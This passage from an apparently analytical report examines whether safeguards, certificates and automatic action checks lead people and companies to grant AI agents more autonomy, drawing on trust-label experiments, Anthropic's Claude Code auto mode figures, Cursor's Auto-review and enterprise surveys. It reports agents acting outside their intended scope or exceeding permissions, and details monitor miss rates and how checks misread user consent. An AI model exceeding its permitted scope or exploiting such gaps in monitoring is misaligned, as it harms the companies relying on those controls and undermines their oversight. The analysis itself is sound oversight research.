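Most experiments on documented safeguards have asked members of the public about certificates. An early one, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each person rated, from 0 to 100, their trust in an AI and their willingness to use it, for one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as choosing music. They then read about a certification label and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. For the high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes uses, they rose by 6.6 and 4.6 points respectively.

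These increases are probably larger than the label's real effect. No control group rated the AI twice without a label, and after several questions about the label, many people could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The label covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but did not give the AI's accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

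Later experiments compared separate groups, and their results conflict. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The first had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. The effect was larger when the label listed the principles of trustworthy AI, although such a list gives no test results. People who had seen a labelled system also had less trust in unlabelled ones. If approvers react the same way, they could choose a worse product with a certificate over a well-tested one without a certificate.

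*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to approval. It asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them without further instructions. The adviser was a human, an AI with no stated quality control, an AI certified by TÜV (a German inspection body), or an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. On average, people gave about €51,700 to the AI with no stated quality control, €54,500 to the certified AI and €56,000 to the AI with the proof. These differences were not statistically significant, and trust was no higher with the certificate or the proof.

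Amounts varied so much between people that the certificate could still have raised the true average by €10,000, or about a fifth. Participants also read that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly, a warning vendors rarely include with their certificates. The experiment is some evidence that people who understand a certificate's limits don't hand over much more money because of it. Participants did feel they understood the AI better when it came with a proof, even though they had learned almost nothing about how it chose investments.

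*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one explanation for the mixed results, which is that labels matter most for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. Timing may also matter. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified AI trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After use, the AI's reliability mattered most for both trust and vigilance. But the certificate made people more disappointed when the AI performed badly, and it helped people using an unreliable AI to follow its correct advice more often.

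This is the most direct evidence here of risk compensation, although it concerns self-reported vigilance. It also gives reason to doubt that experience will correct the problem. A certificate seems to have the most influence before people have seen the agent do the new job, which is when managers approve it. The participants could also learn quickly from a series of results, whereas Larkfield might wait a year for one serious failure.

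People notice how good a safeguard is when the information is easy to read. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for trustworthiness. The better the rating, the more people trusted the product, wanted to use it and would pay for it. They rated products with no label about the same as products with the middle rating. A company might therefore get better decisions by showing its approvers a safeguard's miss rate instead of a certificate that a vendor either has or lacks.

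### The missing experiment

None of these participants was approving an agent on behalf of a company. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) did at least use a real agent. In that study, 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, which can run commands and send messages. The students most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 on a scale of 1 to 5), and they disliked it acting without a preview even when they thought the result was good. People evidently care whether an agent's actions can be undone, but the study did not vary the agent's safeguards.

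No published experiment seems to change only an agent's safeguard, or only whether a person oversees the agent, and measure whether a manager approves it. Green's argument that oversight makes faulty tools acceptable therefore still lacks a direct test.

An experiment on whether a safeguard's existence shifts approval would have to separate that effect from the effect of the protection the safeguard provides. Researchers could do this by writing two approval requests with equal expected harm, since adding a check to the same agent would also reduce the expected harm. In one request, the agent attempts a dangerous action once in every 500 actions, and a check misses 40% of these attempts. In the other, there is no check, and the agent attempts a dangerous action once in every 1,250 actions. In both, one action in 1,250 does damage, so if each incident costs $5,000, the expected harm is $4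 per action.

Managers who care only about expected harm should treat these requests alike. If they approve the agent with the check more often, the check's existence is influencing them separately from its performance. They might have one good reason to prefer that agent, which is that blocked attempts could warn them that something is wrong. The researchers could remove that reason by specifying that nobody sees the blocked attempts.

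A fuller version would add other requests and pay managers according to the simulated results. If each action is worth $3 to the company, the choices that earn the most on average are:

| Dangerous attempts | Safeguard | Expected harm per action | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | None | $10 | Refuse |
| 1 in 500 | Check that misses 40% | $4 | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,250 | None | $4 | Refuse |
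| 1 in 500 | Check that misses 10% | $1 | Approve |
| 1 in 500 | Check with no stated miss rate | $10 × the miss rate | Approve if the manager's estimate is below 30% |
| 1 in 500 | Vendor's SOC 2 report only | $10 | Refuse |

After deciding whether to approve the agent when the check has no stated miss rate, managers would estimate that rate. Approving the agent would be sensible for someone who estimated 20%, even though the estimate might be wrong, but harder to defend for someone who estimated 50%. The SOC 2 report should make no difference, because managers already know how often the agent attempts something dangerous and what that costs. If the report increased approvals anyway, that would strongly support the critics who blame paperwork.

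Researchers could also see which managers would pay to measure the miss rate again. After the managers had approved an agent, the researchers could announce that the vendor had released a new model, and offer a new measurement for less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

The main difficulty would be finding enough managers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 people for each request, or 340 for the matched pair and about 1,000 for all six. Having each manager judge several requests would reduce these numbers, but some managers would then notice what was changing between requests and adjust their answers. Managers in an hour-long paid exercise also would not fear losing their jobs over a wiped database.

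A large company could avoid that last problem by running the experiment on its own approval forms. It could include the check's measured miss rate on forms chosen at random, state on the rest only that a check is in place, and compare how much access approvers grant. The agents would have the same safeguards either way, and the decisions would be real.

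## Usage records from coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents have records of real decisions, because their software can log when a user lets an agent act without asking for permission. These records are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, since nobody assigned the safeguards at random. But they cover people working on their own projects, often for months. The most detailed published figures are from Anthropic and include data from before Anthropic introduced its action check.

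### Autonomy before the action check

In February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time.

Anthropic thinks the rise reflects growing trust, and partly people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Some of the rise may also be because only heavy users reached the high session counts. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

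Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action in advance and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, reported that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

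Most interruptions seem to have been about the quality of the work. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically about safety. Both trends are averages, so the users who interrupted more may not have been the ones who had stopped approving actions.

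The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 to at least 45 by January, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the best sign in the study that people had good reason to supervise less, though an agent can finish a task and still do damage along the way.

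The action check can't explain any of this, since Anthropic had not released it. Other safeguards might explain some of it. Claude Code already had a sandbox, and turning off approvals inside it was less risky than doing so on an ordinary laptop. Anthropic's figures do not separate the two cases.

The study also covered almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude made these judgments from limited information and might have missed reviews that took place elsewhere. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may be doing more of the complex work.

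The 80% figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that safeguards lead to autonomy. Human approval requirements also count as safeguards, and they reduce autonomy by definition. It would be more useful to compare agents that have a technical safeguard, such as restricted permissions, with equally risky agents that don't. Anthropic could probably attempt this, since it had Claude score these actions for both risk and autonomy.

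### A check for people who skipped the prompts

Anthropic introduced the action check on March 25, 2026. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. Some had turned the prompts off, using a setting labeled as dangerous.

The check's fast first pass, used alone, missed about 7% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to the 17% that Anthropic published. Anthropic had therefore accepted about two and a half times as many misses in return for far fewer interruptions. This may well have been sensible, because people who are interrupted too often may switch the check off and lose its protection.

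Both rates come from Anthropic's internal data. The ordinary actions were 10,000 taken by its employees' agents. The 52 dangerous ones came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. At Larkfield, the check might treat a developer's request to "tidy up the test bookings" as permission to delete much more than those bookings.

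Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully.

### From an option to the default

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that the check was available on Team plans at launch and that an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) gives dates for several later steps.

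| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview |
| May | Users on the Pro plan can turn it on |
| June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can turn it on |
| August 14 | It becomes the default in Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By September 28 | It becomes the default on all plans for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code |
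| Late October | It becomes the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

In less than five months, auto mode on Team plans went from requiring an administrator to enable it to being available unless an administrator disabled it.

Anthropic justified the August change by comparing the check with an average user clicking through prompts. By then, users were approving 97% of prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Anthropic suggested that many people were approving prompts by reflex.

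These two percentages are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. If one action in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.8% of prompts. People also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which has little to do with danger. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, who refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, is much better evidence that people miss dangerous commands.

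Settings data from June show that half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic regards many of those rules as equivalent to allowing any command. About 62% had at some point skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all checks skipped. Some of those sessions may have run inside an isolated virtual machine or container, the only places where Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends skipping checks. But many users were evidently removing prompts on their own, even after the check had become available.

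Cost may have been one reason people kept skipping all checks. Until August, Anthropic charged Claude Code users for the extra computation each review needed. It dropped the charge on Pro, Max and Team plans when it announced the new default.

The change of default mainly affected people who had never changed their settings. Someone who had set a different default might see a one-time suggestion to switch, and an administrator's chosen default stayed in place. So the developers who had deliberately turned everything off were the least likely to switch, even though Anthropic had originally built the check for them. The table below shows roughly what would happen to 100 dangerous actions with three kinds of developer.

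| How the developer worked before | Effect of the new default | Let through before | Let through after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped all checks by choice | At most a suggestion to switch | 100 | 100, or 17 if they switch |
| Approved prompts as the testers did | Moves to the check | 86 | 17 |
| Read carefully and caught 90% | Moves to the check | 10 | 17 |

The numbers are rough because the rows mix planted commands with real ones. They still show why a comparison with the average user isn't enough to decide whether the new default suits every company. Anthropic's case for the default is strong if few people review as carefully as the developer in the bottom row, which seems likely. But those few may include the people who look after a company's live database, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

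### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested.

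This suggests that the check prevents the accident Larkfield fears most, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of those with manual approval. Of those flagged sessions, 63 contain serious unrequested harm. If the systems also flag 1,000 auto mode sessions, only 24 contain such harm. But if they flag 3,000, 72 do, and auto mode has caused slightly more harm than manual approval even though the published percentages are the same. The two modes break even when the systems flag auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions.

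They might flag auto mode sessions more often, because an agent that works longer has more chances to do something suspicious, or less often, because the check stops some suspicious actions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and an agent can do more serious harm on a live system than on a prototype. If users followed that advice, sessions with manual approval would look worse even if approval had no effect on harm. The grading may also have made these sessions look worse. Approving a prompt is different from asking for an action, so some of the harm counted in manual sessions could have been something the user saw, understood and wanted.

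The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A company that handles clinics' appointments would probably not agree to that. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of sessions. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large with 500 sessions in each group, but it easily could with 100.

The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, and the experiment with testers found a difference in the same direction. It is reasonable to believe that auto mode is safer than ordinary manual approval. The flagged sessions add only a little evidence for this, and they don't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

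### What companies did

In August, auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or another company's cloud, but Anthropic planned to make it their default in the coming month. It did so within about seven weeks. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described this change on September 28.

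Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained that the change may have loosened a team's safety without anyone approving it. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced its plan in August and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first. Whether safety got looser also depends on how carefully the team had been reading its prompts. But Ganglani presented the change as news in late November, about two months after it happened, which supports the point that people can miss it. Administrators could stop it by setting a different default, turning auto mode off or requiring an older version of the software. If they did nothing, they got auto mode with an update.

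Auto mode is now the default, so a company may be using it without having clearly approved it. Counting the companies that use it would therefore overstate how many decided to trust the check. Companies that turned it on before it became the default, or turned it off afterward, are better evidence of a decision. Anthropic has not said how many did either, but it has described a few that chose to use it.

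Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of prompts were skipping checks altogether. Auto mode probably gave those engineers more protection than they had before. A team at Adobe uses it to build and verify pricing and promotional pages, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. Adobe and Nuro have moved human review to the end of the work, where it can catch a faulty page but can't stop a command from deleting something. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they are weak evidence of how typical customers behave.

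About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the check is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 26 ordinary actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto would learn more by reviewing the actions the check blocked, and even more by finding out what it let through.

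Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). If their agents also take 25% more actions, total harm still falls if the check's miss rate is more than a fifth lower than that of the people it replaced, which is almost certainly true if those people were inattentive. But actions could increase by much more than 25%, because an agent that runs all night may try many things that never become a pull request. The people who adopted auto mode early may also have already been more productive than their colleagues.

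### Cursor's figures

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar check called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Most actions never reach it, because a sandbox or a list of allowed commands already covers them. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Auto-review is on by default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on.

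Cursor's 4% is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only wrongful blocks. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. If they now use Auto-review, their agents can take many actions that the old controls blocked. This may be the clearest case in either company's figures of organizations relaxing their limits when a new safeguard became available.

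Whether these companies were right to relax their old controls depends on what those controls had been blocking. If it was mostly harmless work, the companies have lost very little protection. Cursor tested its check on 6,122 labeled actions from its own developers and on artificial cases in which the agent might, for example, read secrets or touch live data. It also ran the same cases repeatedly to find any that gave inconsistent results. Gomes and McPeak report that the check rarely gets in the way, but they give no miss rate, so a manager relying on their account would have to guess it.

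OpenAI and GitHub do not seem to have published comparable usage figures for their coding agents.

### Whether the check led to more autonomy

Claude Code's autonomy was growing before the automatic check existed, and Anthropic then used the check to justify giving the agent more autonomy by default. Anthropic relied partly on the earlier growth, arguing that people who already ignored or skipped prompts would be safer with an automatic reviewer. It also relied on the check's measured performance. It ran experiments, paid outside specialists to attack the check, strengthened it in response and published many of the results. Anthropic's decision therefore does not fit the claim that a safeguard's mere existence is enough to win approval for more autonomy.

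The case is weaker for the October change, which extended the default to most Claude apps. In announcing the change, Anthropic noted that its published safety data were specifically for Claude Code. It had used what it learned there to improve auto mode across its products, but it gave customers no miss rate for the other apps. A check that recognizes dangerous database commands may be better or worse at recognizing emails that should not be sent. Anthropic may have tested this privately.

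Release notes from Anthropic (2026) contain a smaller example of one safeguard replacing another. Claude can operate a web browser through an extension that has its own permission check for each site. Since September 17, an action in auto mode skips the extension's check if the action check has approved it. Anthropic was fixing a bug that made the extension refuse permission after a page redirected, so the change may be harmless, but it leaves users with one check instead of two. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had added an option to shell command prompts that lets users approve the command and switch to auto mode with one keystroke, so a developer annoyed by a prompt can immediately turn off most future ones.

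Other changes made auto mode stricter. In September, Anthropic added a rule to stop the check from automatically approving certain attempts to get around network limits or reach other customers' systems. It also added a one-time prompt before the agent first reads files outside its working folders.

None of this shows how much the check changed users' behavior, which depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, 250 skip all checks and 750 use manual approval. Once the check is available, either of the following could happen.

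| | All checks skipped | Action check | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 250 | 0 | 750 |
| Check replaces skipping | 50 | 200 | 750 |
| Check replaces manual approval | 250 | 300 | 450 |

If the check replaces skipping, people give agents no more freedom than before and are better protected. If it replaces manual approval, the number of sessions where the agent acts without asking each time rises from 250 to 550, and the result could be better or worse depending on how well people had been reading the prompts. Gusto's account fits the middle row. The new default mostly switched people who had never changed their settings, so it probably shifted behavior towards the bottom row. Anthropic has given only June's figure for the share of sessions that start with all checks skipped, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closer to what happened overall.

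Anthropic's staggered release of the check would allow a better test. Team customers could use it from March, but Pro users only from May. If the share of sessions without manual approval jumped on the Pro plan in late May and stayed flat on Team plans, the check's release would be the most likely cause. Comparing Team and Enterprise customers could similarly isolate the effect of the default, because from mid-August until some time in September both could use the check but only Team customers got it by default. Anthropic can link Claude Code activity across sessions, so it presumably has the data for both comparisons.

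## What companies say in surveys

Usage records show what people let an agent do, but rarely why. In surveys, managers can explain their reasons, including managers at companies that publish no records. However, most surveys on agents come from companies that sell agents, controls for agents or advice on both. These sponsors choose the questions and which answers go in the headline, so the wording of a question matters as much as the percentage reported.

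### Conditions that leaders name

Caylent, a consultancy that builds and runs systems on Amazon's cloud, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 200 senior leaders at US and Canadian companies with at least 1,000 employees. According to Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 98% said they would let agents change live systems on their own under specific conditions, and 83% ranked guardrails at least as high as model intelligence as a way to speed up adoption.

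The 98% includes everyone except the four people who said that no conditions would ever be enough. Larkfield's security engineer might refuse the booking team's request today, but she would still count as a yes if she would accept an agent that had gone two years without an error. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* also lists approval gates among the guardrails from the survey. If a gate means that a person signs off each change, some of the 98% were agreeing to very little autonomy.

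The same leaders were much more cautious about what an agent should do when something breaks. Only 8.5% (17 leaders) wanted it to fix the problem and close the incident by itself, with people reviewing the result later. 30.5% wanted it to alert a person and leave the decision to them, and 23.5% wanted it to attempt a fix that a person could override.

The 83% combines leaders who put guardrails first with those who called it a tie. It also doesn't show whether a guardrail has to work to satisfy them. The list includes the ability to roll back a change, by which a leader could mean a feature described in the vendor's documentation or one her own staff recently tested. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) quotes Caylent's report, which calls such controls "the preconditions" for wider use. Millares adds that the findings point to more business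 for consultancies that design these controls, and Caylent is one of those consultancies.

Leaders also named the teams that were blocking agents: security (54.5%), compliance and risk (48%), legal and procurement (34.5%) and engineers (16%). This is consistent with procedures like GitLab's, which let security staff refuse a purchase. The figures don't show whether those teams made unreasonable demands, because a leader in a hurry may see any careful reviewer as a blocker.

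In a survey by Apono, which sells software for managing privileged access, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had already delayed agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps, 24x7 Magazine reports. This is compatible with Caylent's 98%, because nearly every leader would allow an agent under some conditions and nearly every security team has imposed some. However, a respondent could have answered yes to Apono because of one extra review step on one project.

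A survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) comes closest to measuring how many agents companies stopped for lack of protection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that companies had paused indefinitely or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. Security concerns therefore helped stop roughly one pilot in seven. This is reasonable evidence that some companies make protection a condition of approval. It doesn't show whether a better safeguard would have saved those pilots, or whether a better document would have been enough.

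### How much freedom agents already have

Companies also report how much agents may do today, and the figures range from 6% to about 60%. Fortune (2025) and Gartner (2025) reported low figures from mid-2025. Caylent's figure from August 2026 is much higher, as is one from the research firm Vanson Bourne's survey for the consultancy Avanade, described in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). But Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes another 2026 report with a figure as low as the older ones.

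| Reported by | Sponsor | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 business and technology leaders | Fully trust agents with core processes | 6% |
| Business Standard | Infosys and HfS Research | 500 large companies | Comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data | 12% |
| Gartner | Gartner | 360 IT application leaders | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% |
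| Pogorelec | Avanade | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Chatbots and virtual agents that can act without routine review or finish a process without approval | 59% |
| Caylent | Caylent | 200 senior leaders | Already run agents autonomously on live systems | 59.5% |

Agents improved a lot between mid-2025 and August 2026, so some of the rise is probably real. But much of the spread seems to come from differences in what the surveys asked. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organizations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. A company in the 53% could truthfully tell Caylent that its agents run autonomously on live systems, and tell Gartner that it has no plans for agents without human oversight. Larkfield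 would be such a company, since its agent would deploy code unattended while a person approved every database change.

Avanade's question was even broader. Managers gave almost the same answer, 56%, for robotic process automation, older software that repeats fixed steps and that companies have run unattended for years.

The 53% is some evidence that companies respond sensibly to risk, keeping a person involved when a mistake would do more harm, as they should under the expected-harm formula. Fortune's respondents described a similar pattern, with 43% trusting agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% keeping them to supervised work or processes outside the core business. But these answers are about how risky the task is, so they don't show whether companies also give agents less freedom when the safeguard is worse.

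### Faster approval and better control

In Avanade's survey, 87% of managers thought their AI projects needed faster authorization for the company to stay competitive. Of those managers, 91% also said their company needed more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI, so about 79% of all the managers wanted both. Pogorelec concludes that the people pushing for quicker sign-off are the ones who don't trust it.

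A company can reasonably want approval to be both faster and more effective. Suppose Larkfield's booking team waits six weeks while the security engineer collects a questionnaire and reads the vendor's SOC 2 report. Two days of tests on a copy of the live database would be faster and would tell her more about the agent. But a manager who is tired of refusals might also call for "more effective" approval and mean that more requests should be approved, and the percentages don't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

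Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and few managers would say their controls are good enough. Some did, though, and more often at companies with revenue above $5 billion, where 70% of managers wanted better approval and control, compared with about 90% at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion. The larger companies may already have better controls, or their managers may know less about how the controls work.

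Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or which permissions it had. Showing that speed caused these problems would require the same figures for companies that moved slowly.

### More testing, less automatic approval

The news site VentureBeat asks its readers and panel members whether their organization would let an agent deploy a code or system change to live systems based on automated test results, with no person checking. This is close to the approval decision companies make in practice. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the answers from July and August.

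| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow such changes or are building towards it within a year* | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval* | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |

\* Among organizations that deploy autonomous agents.

August's 56% consists of 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were building towards it.

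Fewer companies let the tests decide in a month when many more of them had testing tools, which is the opposite of what we would expect if adding safeguards simply led companies to approve more. One reason could be that a test only produces information, which may be bad, whereas a sandbox limits damage whether or not anyone looks at it. Larkfield might buy a set of tests in order to stop reviewing deployments, find that the agent double-books patients in four trials out of 200, and decide to keep the reviewer. That would be a rational decision, because the tests had raised its managers' estimate of the harm.

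Of the August respondents who test before release, 61% said an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports 50% for June, but that includes companies that ran no tests. Without them, the June figure is about 54%, so the increase was about 7 percentage points.

These percentages count companies with at least one failure, so they are not miss rates. If each company had released ten agents or features, a 9% chance of failure per release would produce the 61% figure. With 50 releases each, a chance of about 2% would produce it.

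Bad experiences with tests may not explain August's caution, because in July the companies that had suffered such a failure were the least cautious. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that these companies trusted automated tests less than others did, yet were moving faster towards autonomy. The headline of Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the share of them cutting human review as 85%. About 53 of the 108 companies in the sample had had a failure.

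The link between failures and autonomy may mostly reflect how many agents each company uses. Suppose every release has a 5% chance of passing the tests and then failing. A company with three releases has a 14% chance of at least one failure, and a company with 30 has a 79% chance. The company with 30 also has more to gain from dropping human review. Companies that had seen a failure would then be more likely to give agents autonomy, even if the failures had no effect on their decisions.

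The drop from 75% to 56% may also come from asking different people, since each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group (140 people in August). Plumb notes that the share of respondents who were final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. But these decision-makers were more permissive than average in both months (88% in July and 61% in August), so having more of them should have raised the August figure.

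Other differences between the groups could still matter. Reported use of OpenAI's tools nearly doubled in a month, and companies rarely adopt business software that fast. The August group probably happened to include more OpenAI customers, so it may also have differed in its attitude to human review. August looks like the exception when compared with June, when 66% of all respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. The comparable figure in August was 47%.

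Reported willingness to give agents autonomy can also rise abruptly. PYMNTS (2026) reported that the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% that November. Opinions may be changing this fast, but two readings are too few to establish a trend.

VentureBeat's figures show that adopting automated tests and relying on their results without human approval are separate choices. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review, a safeguard that limits autonomy, to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, while 21% chose automated tests. VentureBeat could also check its existing responses to see whether the companies using OpenAI's tools were the ones keeping human approval.

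### Confidence, written rules and practice

EMA's survey gives the clearest sign that leaders can trust a protection they have not put in place. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of companies were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% actually limited agents to that access. At least 61% were therefore confident without having set the limit. Most of the 67% that had not set it relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

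Cequence, which commissioned the survey, sells security for agents and benefits if companies worry about this gap. The 94% also includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. Still, the sponsor's interest can't easily explain why the same people gave both answers. EMA's Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, places the gap "between what's written down and what's enforced", which is close to what organizational researchers mean by decoupling.

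At 65% of the companies, an agent had acted outside its intended scope, including 29% where this had a measurable effect on the organization and about 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm. The sample included companies that were still evaluating agents, as TechInformed points out, so the rate among companies past that stage may be higher. Some of the companies that reported no incident may also have missed one, since 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% said their agents never exceeded their permissions.

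Safeguards differ in what they do when an agent goes beyond its scope. In the survey that found 13% of organizations with fully autonomous agents, 38% required human approval in that situation, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically. A log helps Larkfield find out who deleted the appointments, but it doesn't restore them.

KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports that 91% of executives say their organizations have AI governance policies. "Work around" could mean anything from pasting a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot to switching off an agent's permission checks, and executives see only some of what their employees do. Avanade asked managers somewhat narrower questions and got much lower figures, with 32% believing that people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve and 31% reporting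 unapproved tools.

None of these surveys shows whether executives who know that employees get around a policy still cite it as a reason to approve an agent. If they do, that would fit the criticism that approval rests on paperwork. But they might instead have stopped relying on the policy and asked for settings that employees can't change.

Human oversight can be just as weak. HFS Research and the technology company Altimetrik surveyed 505 senior executives at very large companies. Human review of AI decisions was the main form of governance at 53% of the companies, but only 18% could question the reasoning behind what they approved. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 35% of the companies depended mainly on reviewers who could not question the AI's reasoning. Green's argument that oversight makes faulty tools acceptable depends on reviewers like these. It also depends on companies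 refusing the tools if there were no reviewers, and the survey did not collect evidence on that. Reviewers may also catch a bad result without understanding how the AI reached it.

The surveys offer limited, indirect evidence about re-verification. Most companies in EMA's survey let agents connect to outside tools only if the tools were on an approved list, but just 49% of those companies had a team that regularly maintained and audited the list. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organizations monitored only whether their live agents were running properly, while 23% automatically checked whether the agents' answers were right. Monitoring only whether an agent is running properly would miss one that responds quickly but deletes the wrong records. Neither survey asked whether anyone had tested the safeguards by attempting a forbidden action.

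### Companies with governance tools

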